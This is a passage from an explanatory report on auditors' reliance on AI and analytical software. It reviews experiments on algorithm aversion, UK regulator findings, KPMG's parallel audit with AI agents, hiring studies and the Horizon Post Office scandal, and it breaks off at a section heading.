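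Some auditors read that the firm's evidence came from its in-house valuation group, and others that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. The evidence was otherwise identical, and so was the description of its accuracy and reliability. The bank's method also varied. In one version management updated the values in fixed steps from detailed market data, and in the other it relied on the judgment of loan officers and credit analysts. The auditors then proposed an adjustment, with these averages:

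| How the bank updated its property values | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps and market data | $19.81 million | $11.20 million |
| Judgment of its staff | $22.13 million | $19.94 million |

When the bank followed fixed steps, auditors who heard from the human specialists proposed correcting 71% of the disputed $28 million, while those who heard from the AI system proposed correcting 40%. This difference left an extra $8.6 million of doubtful earnings in the accounts. When the bank relied on its staff's judgment, the difference between the two groups was small and could be due to chance.

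The effect of the bank's method is less certain. The researchers excluded 29 of the 199 auditors who had completed the case because they misremembered the source of the evidence or the bank's method. With all 199 included, the AI's disadvantage no longer differs significantly by method (the one-tailed p-value rises from 0.02 to 0.16). The published version keeps the claim but describes the contrast as one between relatively objective and subjective inputs.

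The auditors' ratings suggest how the effect came about. Auditors rated management's evidence more highly when it came from a structured process, whether they had heard from their firm's AI system or from a colleague. But higher ratings went with smaller adjustments only among those who had heard from the AI system. Apparently, they found it easier to accept a client's structured evidence over an AI system's advice than over a colleague's. The structure was a poor reason to side with the client, because management had chosen the inputs, and replacing one price index could change the value of the collateral behind every loan.

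These auditors may have discounted Amadeus because it was unfamiliar rather than because it was a machine, and the same doubt applies to the Danish physicians. Only 4% of the auditors had worked with an AI system on an audit. They did accept that their firm considered the system credible, rating this 5.61 out of 7, compared with 5.92 for the human specialists, a difference that could be due to chance. The firm's endorsement was not enough to give the two sources equal influence.

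The explanation that comes with an estimate may also matter. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, predicted that auditors think less deeply about evidence when the specialist's explanation is vague, and then rely on whether the specialist is human or machine as a shortcut. If that is right, a firm that wants auditors to give equal weight to its software and its specialists should provide detailed explanations for the figures from both.

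### Giving the auditor some control

Letting auditors contribute to the estimate might reduce this aversion. In *Control issues*, Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues (2024) studied how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI for fair value estimates. The study concerns perceived control and "locus of control", the extent to which people believe events depend on their own actions. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, cite it as one of several studies in which algorithm aversion makes auditors reluctant to rely on advanced tools.

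Control is also one route to psychological ownership, so auditors' input could plausibly help with estimates, as it seems to with flags. But input can change the advice as well as the auditor's attitude to it. Suppose the software expects a product's sales to grow by 5% a year and management expects 9%. If the auditor enters management's 9% and the software gives it half the weight, the estimate rises to 7%. The auditor may then accept the software's figure more readily, but its gap with management's figure has halved before anyone has examined the disagreement. A firm could avoid this by also keeping an estimate made without the auditor's input and showing both.

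### Software described as able to learn

Auditors may also trust software more if they believe it can adapt. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023), 100 auditors with an average of 7.5 years of experience audited an oil and gas company that owned a patent on drilling technology. The company had already reduced the patent's recorded value by $13.2 million. The audit firm's valuation software forecast slower sales growth, which implied a further loss of $10.5 million.

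Some auditors read that the software used fixed algorithms, and others read that its algorithms could learn and improve. The researchers also varied the uncertainty, using two versions of a graph of four natural gas price forecasts. The forecasts had the same average in both versions, but they were smooth and similar in one, and fluctuated and diverged in the other.

| Forecasts of gas prices | Adjustment, learning software | Adjustment, fixed software |
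|---|---|---|
| More uncertain | $6.59 million | $4.97 million |
| Less uncertain | $5.74 million | $6.73 million |

When prices were uncertain, auditors proposed larger adjustments if they believed the software could learn, although the evidence for that difference alone is weak (p = 0.06, one-tailed). The overall pattern, in which this belief mattered more under uncertainty, was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.04). The experiment had no human specialist for comparison, so it can't show whether the ability to learn removes algorithm aversion.

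In a second experiment, 145 people with business degrees, recruited online, acted as managers valuing the patent for the company. Each gave a first estimate, saw the software's figure and then gave a final estimate. This let the researchers use a different measure, the weight of advice. When uncertainty was greater, participants again gave more weight to software they believed could learn.

In this second experiment, the software's figure was always 20% below the participant's own first estimate. For the same patent, someone who started at $10 million saw $8 million, and someone who started at $20 million saw $16 million. This is a good way to compare influence because everyone faces the same relative disagreement, but it couldn't show whether participants were right to rely more on the learning software.

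The auditors in the first experiment saw no evidence that the learning software was more accurate. The researchers described both versions as equally well tested so that the learning software wouldn't simply seem better. In Gies Business' *Study* (2025), which reports the version published in *The Accounting Review*, Ulla observes that how a firm describes its system can significantly influence how much people rely on it. A firm could use such a description to encourage justified trust, but it would work just as well for software that learns the wrong things.

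### Advice that threatens the auditor's self-image

Auditors in these experiments responded to features of the software, but Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) argue in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* that some of the resistance to AI comes from how experienced auditors feel about their own skills. When the researchers asked auditors to rank those skills, they tended to put analytical thinking near the top and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom, but their firms keep stressing digital skills.

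The researchers asked some auditors to write about their strongest skill and others about their weakest. All of them then assessed a discount rate, the rate that converts future income into a value today. In every case, management had proposed an aggressive rate and a valuation specialist pointed this out. The researchers varied how heavily the specialist had relied on AI but kept the specialist's qualifications and conclusion the same.

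Auditors who had written about their weakest skill gave less weight to the advice when it relied heavily on AI, and they considered the specialist less competent. Auditors who had written about their strongest skill did not discount the advice in this way. A second experiment in *Study* (Moone, 2026) added a neutral group who wrote about their commute to work. Auditors who had written about their strongest skill gave AI-based advice more weight than this group did.

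A human specialist gave the advice in every version, so aversion to AI can extend to a colleague who uses it. A firm that replaces Amadeus with a specialist who consults it may therefore still face this aversion.

Auditors who discounted the advice were more likely to accept management's aggressive rate. Their skepticism toward the AI made them less skeptical of the client. The writing exercise costs little and could help in cases like this one, where the advice was sound. It is not known whether the exercise would also make auditors more willing to accept bad advice, and a firm should find out before using it widely. Peecher and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to training in AI.

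### Whether automating one task affects the next

Advisory systems could also affect work done without them. In a proposal for two experiments, Holmstrom and Peters predict that generative AI, which produces text and analyses on request, will reduce auditors' motivation and so weaken their judgment in the next task. The proposal contains no findings.

They start from self-determination theory, which holds that people are motivated when they feel in control of their work, competent and connected to others. An auditor who only records what the AI has concluded has less control and less chance to learn. Juniors who ask software instead of colleagues may also feel more isolated.

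In the first experiment, junior auditors would examine a bank's expected loan losses. One group would do the work themselves, and the other would have a built-in chatbot do most of it and then document the result. Both groups would work for the same total time and spend about as long on each loan, so that a difference in motivation couldn't come from one group doing more work. They would then answer questions about their motivation and take a short test of careful thinking.

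The second experiment would repeat this task with more senior auditors, then give everyone a different client's loan losses to assess without AI. Some problems in the new case would be visible in a single piece of information, such as market conditions. Others would emerge only when the auditor combined several pieces, such as returns on a type of property and developments in its region. The software would record how long each auditor spent on each item. If automation weakens motivation as predicted, auditors who had used the chatbot should miss more of the problems that require combining information.

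Between the two tasks, some auditors would rank reasons for finding their work rewarding, and the rest would rank something irrelevant. If lower motivation causes the harm, this reminder should help the chatbot group more.

The design would detect a harm that a firm could easily overlook, because the automated task itself might go well. But Holmstrom and Peters plan for 120 auditors in each experiment, with 30 per group in the second. Comparing two groups of 30 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, so a moderate decline in judgment could go unnoticed. A single session also can't show what happens to juniors who learn the job alongside such software for years.

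### What a written case leaves out

Random assignment makes the differences between groups in these experiments fairly credible, but the levels within each group are a less reliable guide to real audits. The experiments don't establish that 26% of auditors in practice follow up on warning signs from tests they have inherited. The Dutch auditors without charts spent less than 13 minutes on average with the data, whereas a real audit team might return to the same account over several weeks.

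It is hard to say in which direction this distorts the results. Participants may suspect that the researchers have hidden something in the case and look for it harder than usual. Budget pressure is also milder in a written case than in an office where a manager is asking why the work is late. On the other hand, when a real auditor lets a warning sign pass, a colleague may catch it. Li's *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors’ data analytics journey* lists social contexts and interactions among the possible obstacles to skepticism when auditors use data analytics, and these are largely absent when a participant reads a case alone.

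The adjustments in the estimate experiments aren't final either. An auditor would recommend them before the partner discusses the matter with the client. Senior leaders at one firm told the researchers in the bank experiment that partners would probably take such recommendations into account, so a smaller recommended adjustment matters, but the $8.6 million shortfall might shrink or grow at a later stage.

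Auditors also can't learn from a single case whether to trust the system. They may treat Amadeus much as they would a human specialist after seeing it value a hundred loan portfolios correctly, or ignore it after seeing it fail twice.

Ulla and Commerford published their results in 2025 but collected the auditors' responses in 2021, before chatbots became common office tools. Because gas prices rose sharply that year, the researchers had to adjust for how closely each auditor had followed prices. Auditors who now use AI every day may have become less averse to it. If so, the size of these effects is out of date, even if the reasons behind them still apply.

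### Why auditors can rely on systems too much and too little

Regulators warn auditors about automation bias, but most of these experiments found that auditors gave software too little weight. These findings don't rule out automation bias, because in the cases of the charts, the bank's loans, the patent and the discount rate, auditors received a flag or an estimate that deserved serious attention, never one that was plainly wrong. The experiments could therefore show whether auditors reject right advice, but not whether they accept wrong advice.

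Auditors' incentives also differ with the task. When software flags an item, the auditor has more work to do, and when its estimate contradicts the client's, the auditor has to argue with the client. If the software finds nothing unusual or agrees with the client's figure, the auditor can finish. An auditor short of time could therefore trust the software except when it raises a problem, without having a general bias for or against software.

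| What the system puts forward | Easiest response | If the system is right | If the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag or an estimate that contradicts the client | Discount it | A misstatement remains (under-reliance) | The client's correct figure remains |
| No flag, or an estimate that agrees with the client | Accept it | The client's correct figure remains | A misstatement remains (over-reliance) |

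The source of an output can affect how tempted auditors are to choose the easiest response. Auditors were more willing to pursue a warning sign from a test that felt like their own, and to challenge a structured client estimate when a human specialist supported them. They are presumably less willing to follow up when doing so takes more effort, as apparently happens when most flags turn out to be false alarms.

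Both errors can occur in the same audit. Suppose a tool flags 20 of 1,000 transactions. Ten of the 20 are misstated, and so are five of the 980 it passes. An auditor who follows up on 30% of the flags and checks nothing else will find three misstatements on average. The auditor misses seven by ignoring correct flags and five by trusting the tool about the transactions it passed. A manager who saw the ignored flags and concluded that the auditor was too skeptical of the software would overlook those five.

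In every cell of the table, the easiest response leaves management's figure in place. Ignoring a correct flag, discounting a correct estimate, and accepting a clean result that is wrong all favor the client, although the first two may look like independence from the AI. Unlike random errors, these mistakes don't cancel out over many audits, and they are most useful to a management that wants to overstate its earnings.

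The bias is partial. Even the auditors who discounted Amadeus most proposed correcting 40% of the disputed amount, and an auditor who fears an inspection may rather argue with the client than with the regulator. An auditor who relies on a faulty machine estimate could also harm an honest client by insisting on an adjustment. To measure how common each mistake is, researchers would have to give the same auditors both correct and incorrect output, some agreeing with the client and some contradicting it, and record what they do in all four combinations.

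## What is known from audit firms and businesses that use these systems

Audit firms have used analytical software on real clients for years, so researchers could use their records to answer questions that experiments with invented clients leave open. Most of what the firms have published is about how many people use the software or how much time it saves. Neither figure is evidence of better decisions, because an audit team can use a tool on every job and finish sooner while missing the same errors as before.

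### What the six largest UK firms kept track of

The most detailed official account of the firms' own monitoring is the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), which covers BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. In April 2024 the regulator asked each firm how it approves automated tools for assessing risk or obtaining audit evidence, and what it does once teams are using them. It then met the firms, read their policies and examined a small sample of tools. The findings date from 2024, when some tools already used machine learning to find unusual journal entries but the firms used generative AI only for chatbots and similar aids.

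All six firms tested a tool before approving it, for example by comparing its output with the expected output or reviewing its code. Firms often ran a pilot as well, sometimes on lower-risk audits. Tests like these can show that a journal tool works as designed, but not whether auditors follow up on what it finds, which the Dutch auditors with inherited charts did not do adequately. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations or restrictions on the approval form. Others said they covered these in training and guidance.

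After approval, the firms mostly monitored their more widely used tools, mainly to count the teams using them, typically for licensing. One firm compared usage with targets. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality, although a tool's role sometimes came up when a firm investigated the causes of a poor audit. The FRC encouraged the firms to develop ways to measure this so that they could invest in the tools that help most and notice any that don't help.

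A usage target is a poor substitute because a team can meet it by running the tool and ignoring the results. The target may also do harm if teams run the tool on clients whose data are unsuitable for it.

The firms would also have had trouble measuring quality with the records they kept. They generally relied on blocking downloads and removing old copies of a tool, and didn't check that teams used only approved, current versions. Some older tools had never been through the formal approval process. To compare audits done with and without a tool, a firm needs to know which version each team had and what the team did with its output.

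### What inspectors found a year later

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) does not report that any of the six firms has begun to measure how its tools affect audit quality. The FRC's inspections of the firms' quality systems covered how they monitor the appropriate use of technology, and the FRC published no finding against any firm in that area. But a firm can make sure its staff use a tool as intended without knowing whether the tool improves their audits. The FRC plans a separate review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI.

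Inspectors increasingly see software that scores transactions or matches evidence automatically, but found little generative AI in the audits they examined. Nearly all of those audits were for financial years that ended between June 2024 and May 2025, so the firms may now be using much more generative AI.

Nobody could tell from the inspection grades whether KPMG's software had helped, because the samples are small, inspectors tend to select risky audits, and the audits differ from year to year. Of the audits that the FRC inspected at the six largest firms, 83% needed no more than limited improvements, compared with 86% the year before. KPMG's share rose from 90% to 95%, a difference of one audit in 20. ICAEW, which inspects KPMG's audits of smaller and private organizations, rated five of eight good or acceptable, down from ten of ten a year earlier.

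A firm could test whether a tool improves audits by giving it to randomly chosen teams first and comparing their audits with those of the teams still waiting. Comparing overall grades would require many audits. In 2025, KPMG's internal reviewers examined 97 audits and rated 66% of them fully compliant. If a tool raised that to 76%, the firm would need about 320 audits with the tool and 320 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At 97 reviews a year, that would take more than six years. Tracking what happens to each item the tool flags would be quicker, because one audit can produce hundreds of flags.

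Individual inspection findings show more than the grades do about how auditors handle a tool's output. On one EY audit, the team used data analytics on every transaction in a material revenue stream, which left material variances in the journals for receivables and cash. Inspectors found inadequate evidence of how the team had tested a significant portion of the journals behind those variances. KPMG's own reviewers found weaknesses in how teams ran analytics routines, in their tests of the data used to identify journals, and in the evidence that high-risk journals were appropriate. The FRC's *KPMG LLP Audit Quality Inspection and Supervision 2025* (2025) had already noted that findings about journals recurred from earlier inspections and also appeared in the firm's internal monitoring.

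These cases don't show that software made anyone less careful. Auditors neglected journals before they had such tools, and a team that did the work but didn't record it can receive the same criticism. In the EY case, though, the software had flagged the variances to the team and the weakness came afterwards, so a better detector would not have fixed it.

Some firms now look for curiosity when they hire, partly because they worry about over-reliance on automated output. The FRC describes this in a case study on culture but gives no evidence that the new recruits question the software more often.

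### KPMG's audit with more than 100 agents

The tools in those inspections handle parts of an audit. KPMG has since tried AI on all phases of one, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026). The client was an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized London-listed companies. More than 100 AI agents worked on its accounts while a conventional team did the real audit. KPMG did not rely on the experiment, called Project Exponential, when it signed its audit opinion.

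The agents gathered data, analyzed and documented it, drafted conclusions and suggested next steps. Staff set the agents' objectives, told them about the company and its previous audits, checked their work periodically and challenged their conclusions. An audit partner then signed off on the experimental audit. In one area, a person had to step in because an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents.

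Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said that the AI "was able to go so much deeper" than the regular team in several cases, and sometimes asked better questions. This is KPMG's own judgment of a product it hopes to sell. The Irish Times gives no examples of the questions and no count of the misstatements either team found. KPMG had not answered a request for more details when ITPro published *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*.

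The design of KPMG's parallel audit could support a much stronger claim. Because both teams examined the same accounts, KPMG could mix their questions and have experienced auditors rate them without knowing which came from the AI. It could also count the misstatements that only one team found. Evidence from a single company would still be anecdotal, but KPMG plans to extend the project to as many as 20 larger audits. PwC has run several parallel audits, also without relying on the AI.

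A parallel audit can't show how the agents would influence the people who sign a real opinion, since those people were free to ignore the agents. The experimental team did have to review the agents' work, but one reported intervention is little evidence of how well it did so, because the team may have caught the only serious mistake or just one of ten.

KPMG could estimate how many errors its staff miss by planting some of its own. Suppose it hides 20 errors in the agents' work, and the staff find 12 of them along with six genuine ones. If genuine errors are about as hard to find as planted ones, the staff have found about 60% of the genuine errors too. That would suggest about ten genuine errors in total, with four still undetected.

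The experiment doesn't show what such an audit would cost. KPMG spent four months building the agents with a team that included two partners and a director, but declined to say how large the team was. Burnet said that the technology could not yet run thousands of audits and that few companies had clean enough data.

### Reviewing only the last step

David Gartside, head of digital technology at Grant Thornton, a smaller competitor, has warned against handing most of an audit to agents and having a person check only the end, according to a summary of a Financial Times interview on the Greek business site ot.gr. He compares the danger to the complacency of drivers in partly self-driving cars. Someone who sees only the final result may be unable to spot a fundamental mistake made at the start.

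Suppose an audit has ten steps, and the agents get each step right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and no later step corrects an earlier one, all ten steps are right in about 82 of every 100 audits. Of the 18 that go wrong, only about two contain an error in the last step. A person who carefully rechecks only that step against the information fed into it would miss the errors in the other 16.

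Some early errors do no damage, and a reviewer may notice others because the final figures make no sense. But an early error can also make the later work look correct. If an agent leaves one subsidiary's sales out of the population to be tested, every test of the remaining sales may pass.

KPMG's staff checked the agents during the work as well as at the end, so Gartside's criticism doesn't apply to Project Exponential. It applies better to a future version in which people check the agents less. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) describes the firm's plan to pilot agents that choose which other agents should do a task and then launch the next steps. An early mistake by these agents could be choosing the wrong procedure.

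A log would help a reviewer trace such a mistake. KPMG says its system records every interaction between an agent and a document, including when it happened and what the agent did, according to Sky News Arabia's *KPMG تختبر أول عملية تدقيق شاملة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. But the log is unlikely to help when the result looks clean, because nobody would have a reason to open it.

Grant Thornton is trying out "cognitive forcing", in which auditors form their own judgment before they see the AI's. This preserves the auditors' first answers, so the firm could learn how often they change their minds and in which direction. The method takes some of the time that the software is supposed to save. ot.gr reports no results from the trial.

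Both firms have a commercial interest in what they say. KPMG wants clients to accept AI-based audits. Grant Thornton has less money to build them than the four largest firms do, and gains if clients value human judgment more. Grant Thornton's argument about early errors doesn't depend on its motives, but how often such errors happen in real audits is still unknown.

### What faster work shows

The firms' claims about speed are more specific than their claims about quality. KPMG (2026) says in a press release about its American audit platform that analyzing every transaction in selected areas has shortened timelines by up to three and a half weeks on some engagements. More than 125 teams in the United States and 500 worldwide have used the platform. The three and a half weeks is a maximum from an unstated number of audits, so the average saving could be much smaller.

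According to the release, the saving comes from clients no longer having to retrieve large numbers of supporting documents by hand. That is a benefit, but auditors used those documents as evidence. A delivery note, or the lack of one, can expose an invented sale that looks ordinary in the ledger. Whether the faster audit is as good depends on what the auditors examine instead, and the release includes no figures for errors found or missed.

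*Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) examined the preparation of accounts rather than their audit, using a survey of 277 accountants and records from 79 small and mid-sized companies. Accountants who used generative AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't. They also spent about 8.5% less of their time on routine data entry and had more time for tasks such as talking to clients and checking quality. AI use was also associated with finishing monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and keeping a general ledger that was 12% more detailed.

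These accountants and companies were not randomly assigned to use AI. More capable accountants may have adopted the software first, and they might have served more clients even without it. The 55% is therefore a difference between users and non-users, and giving AI to a typical accountant could have a smaller effect.

The extra detail is also an imperfect measure of quality. Splitting a travel account into separate accounts for flights, hotels and meals helps managers see where the money went, but the ledger would be just as detailed if the software put a hotel bill under flights. To measure accuracy, someone would have to check a sample of entries against the original documents without knowing whether a person or the software had classified them.

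### An AI that interviews while a recruiter decides

KPMG claims that AI asks better questions. The best field evidence on whether better questions help the person who decides comes from hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire.

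Compared with human interviews, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. These increases are relative to all applicants in each group. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI.

Random assignment makes it credible that the interviewer caused these differences. More offers alone would not be an improvement, because recruiters might have become less strict, but the additional recruits were about as likely to stay as the others. If 100 people started work after human interviews and 80 of them stayed for 30 days, the corresponding numbers after AI interviews would be 118 and about 94, which is just under 80%. The 80 is invented, but the comparison works for any starting number.

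Thirty-day retention covers only a short period and doesn't measure how well people do the job. Still, the experiment shows that an AI can improve a measurable result by changing the evidence a person sees, without recommending a decision. Because the AI interviewer made no recommendations, the experiment didn't test whether recruiters would have judged them well.

Unlike most job applicants, who want the interviewer to learn what they can do, a finance director who has invented sales wants the auditor to learn as little as possible. An AI that asks every standard question thoroughly might help with honest clients but miss the evasive answer that would make an experienced auditor suspicious, though nobody has tested this in the field.

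### Managers who overrode a hiring test

An older study, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), looked at what happens when people get a recommendation and are free to reject it. It used records from 15 companies that employed low-skilled service workers. The companies had introduced an online test that rated each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red. Managers saw the rating and made the hiring decision.

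The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with locations that didn't yet. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. This is fairly good evidence that the test caused the difference, though weaker than a randomized experiment, because the companies may have changed other things at the same time.

The researchers then counted exceptions, cases in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had mostly based their exceptions on good private information, such as an impression from an interview, the exceptions should have improved the results.

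The researchers knew how long each worker stayed, so they could do more than calculate an override rate. They had no such data for most applicants managers rejected. To partly make up for this, they looked at green applicants whom a manager had passed over and hired later. These workers tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them.

The evidence about overriding the test is weaker than the evidence about the test itself, because the study did not randomly assign managers to override it more often. Managers who ignore the test might also run unpleasant workplaces that people leave quickly. The researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter service in return for higher output.

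The hiring study is evidence against letting people override a proven tool without ever checking how their exceptions turn out. It does not show that auditors should never overrule software. The companies hired many people for similar jobs and soon found out how long they stayed, which made it possible to build a useful test and check it. Also, nobody was trying to defeat the test, whereas someone may be trying to defeat a tool that ranks journal entries. In that case, an auditor who departs from the ranking may be the only person looking in the right place.

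### What surveys add

At Grant Thornton, 83% of staff use generative AI every week, according to ot.gr. A survey by the research company Gartner found that 93% of audit leaders were using AI in some way, but only 38% had a strategy for it. Only 30% used it for audit testing or writing scripts, while research, brainstorming about risks, planning and drafting reports were more common uses. ITPro's report of the survey doesn't give the number of respondents. It quotes a Gartner analyst as saying that the high rate of use was not generally leading to better strategic insights.

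The 93% figure is therefore very weak evidence about advisory systems. It includes both auditors who ask a chatbot to improve the wording of a report and auditors who let software choose which payments to examine. Only the second group has handed over part of the decision about where to look.

Other surveys have measured whether people who depend on audits trust AI. In a passage about investors' concerns, ot.gr reports that the Centre for Public Interest Audit found 15% of respondents had little or no confidence in how auditors use AI. Sky News Arabia reports that the center also found 23% of audit committee chairs at large companies had only limited confidence. Respondents worried about weaker skepticism and about AI inventing plausible information. Neither news report gives the number of respondents or the wording of the questions, so the gap between 15% and 23% may not reflect a real difference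 in confidence.

The other 85% were not necessarily confident, since some may have been neutral or had no opinion. Those who were confident had little basis for it if their auditors had never measured how the tools affected quality. An audit committee could get more useful numbers by asking its auditor how many of the tool's flags the team followed up on, and how many errors the team found when it checked entries that the tool had passed.

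## Inquiries into cases where people acted on what a system reported

Audit firms seldom measure how often their staff act wrongly on a tool's output. Elsewhere, judges and public inquiries have used legal powers to obtain internal documents and reconstruct such mistakes, though only after serious harm. Two of the fullest records concern Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, and the Dutch tax office's checks on childcare benefit. Horizon added up transactions and had no model of what was normal, so it wasn't AI. But people treated its arithmetic as proof of missing money, then decided case by case whom to suspend, pursue for debt or prosecute.

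### How Horizon reported a shortfall

The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, had to use it. The Court of Appeal, in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), described how it worked. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold, and the subpostmaster counted what was there:

shortfall = amount calculated by Horizon − amount counted.

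Suppose Horizon calculated £30,000 and the subpostmaster counted £26,000. Somebody might have stolen the £4,000 or paid it out by mistake. But if a software fault had inflated Horizon's figure, the £4,000 had never existed. A Post Office auditor could recount the cash carefully and confirm the £26,000, but the recount would not show whether Horizon's figure was wrong.

Mr Justice Fraser, who heard a group action by subpostmasters in the High Court, identified 25 bugs in the system that could affect branch accounts and found evidence that 22 of them had a lasting effect. One witness, who trained other subpostmasters, had moved £2,000 between two terminals following the routine steps and watched it disappear from the system. The Post Office told the court that this was impossible, but the judge believed the witness.

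Horizon also limited what subpostmasters could do about a shortfall. A branch couldn't start a new trading period until the subpostmaster had declared its accounts complete, and the software provided no way to dispute a figure. Subpostmasters could call a helpline, but the Post Office treated the shortfalls they challenged as undisputed debts. In practice they could pay the money themselves, have it taken from future income, or declare cash that wasn't there. Some declared the missing cash, which is the crime of false accounting.

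### From a cash count to a conviction

Most of the 42 prosecutions before the Court of Appeal began when Post Office auditors found a shortfall. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, had better evidence in its record of every keystroke in a branch and its logs of known errors. The Post Office had a contractual right to all of it, but getting the keystroke record took time and money, so in disputes it used summary management data instead. As far as the court knew, none of the 42 defendants received the error logs.

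| Who could have stopped a case | How | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Subpostmaster | By showing that the loss was not real | No error logs and no means of disputing the figure in Horizon |
| Post Office auditor | By reporting that a cash count cannot explain a shortfall | No independent calculation of what the branch should hold |
| Post Office investigator or prosecutor | By getting Fujitsu's records before accusing anyone | The cost, and an employer that insisted Horizon was reliable |
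| Defense lawyer | By challenging the software | No error logs |
| Judge or jury | By doubting the figure | Little evidence of faults to set against it |

The Post Office reversed the burden of proof by expecting subpostmasters to show that a shortfall wasn't their responsibility and to pay if they couldn't. Their contract made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, or by their assistants, but the Post Office told them they were liable for all losses.

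The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, explained in the first volume of its report why many defendants pleaded guilty. Defendants often faced charges of both theft and false accounting. A theft conviction would probably mean immediate imprisonment, while a guilty plea to false accounting would probably bring a suspended or community sentence. A person who had taken nothing but had signed a false statement to keep the branch open therefore had good reason to plead guilty to false accounting, so the plea was weak evidence that any money was missing.

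An internal Post Office report of August 2010 cited past prosecutions as evidence that subpostmasters were guilty and the Horizon software was sound. This reasoning was circular, because those prosecutions had relied on Horizon. A detector that learns from its reviewers' answers has a similar weakness. The report also considered an independent review, but warned that the Post Office would have to disclose the review in court and that any sign of doubt would halt every prosecution. The Post Office didn't commission one until 2012.

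### Computer evidence in court

English law made Horizon's figures difficult to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed the section around the time Horizon reached the branches. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and in the Horizon cases Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. Clapton (2024), an internal audit manager, writes in *When Computer Says No* that the law validated automation bias through this presumption.

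The presumption was only part of the problem, since prosecutors also had a legal duty to disclose material that might undermine their case. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) reports that the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions, both because a fair trial had been impossible and because prosecuting these people at all was an affront to the public conscience. Solicitors Journal's *Going postal* notes that some of those whose convictions were quashed had pleaded guilty.

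In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining Horizon convictions by statute, without waiting for individual appeals. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly. Under the old rule, prosecutors might have to prove the reliability of every phone record or card payment, even where nobody seriously doubted it. A narrower rule could require the owner of a system to hand over its error logs whenever a case depends on a disputed figure. Those logs would have helped the subpostmasters more than a general certificate that Horizon worked, which the Post Office would presumably have been willing to sign.

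### Mistaken trust or refusal to look

Automation bias does not fully explain what happened, because some of the people involved had been warned. The inquiry found that certain Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses and gains. It also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known of the errors.

The Court of Appeal quoted documents that support this. By April 2001, Royal Mail's own engineers had seen "phantom" sales appear on a branch's terminal, but Fujitsu still blamed the operators. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff considered a note about a bug affecting some 40 branches. A listed risk of one proposed correction was that it "could potentially highlight to branches that Horizon can lose data". In 2013, a subpostmaster reported a phantom cheque, and a senior Post Office official replied that "we have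 enough on with people asking us to look at things".

Better training about automation bias helps people who sincerely trust a system, but it does little for an organization that finds the truth inconvenient. The Post Office lost nothing by accepting a shortfall, because the subpostmaster paid, whereas doubting it meant buying data from Fujitsu and reopening old cases. Like the auditors who discounted flags in experiments, the Post Office took the course that made less trouble for itself. Later, however, it spent more than £100 million of public money resisting the subpostmasters' group action, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

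### Who has answered for Horizon

Subpostmasters were the first to be held responsible for the shortfalls that Horizon falsely reported. The inquiry estimates that about 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were convicted on Horizon evidence, and that the Post Office suspended thousands. Families attribute 13 suicides to the false shortfalls. Williams, who is barred from ruling on liability and had no medical evidence, could not say definitively that Horizon caused the suicides, but he regards it as a real possibility.

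Taxpayers have since taken on much of the financial cost. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports payments of about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants by September 30, 2026. Fujitsu has accepted a moral obligation to contribute, but the chair of a parliamentary committee complains in LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* that the company has not set out an amount or a timetable.

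There is still no official finding on which individuals could have stopped the Post Office Horizon prosecutions and chose not to. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that the police are focusing on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 of them under caution, but are still preparing the files that prosecutors need for a charging decision. The inquiry's first volume covers the human impact and compensation. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote in July that the other five volumes were some months away because he must first warn the people he intends to criticize and consider their replies.

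### A high score without a reason

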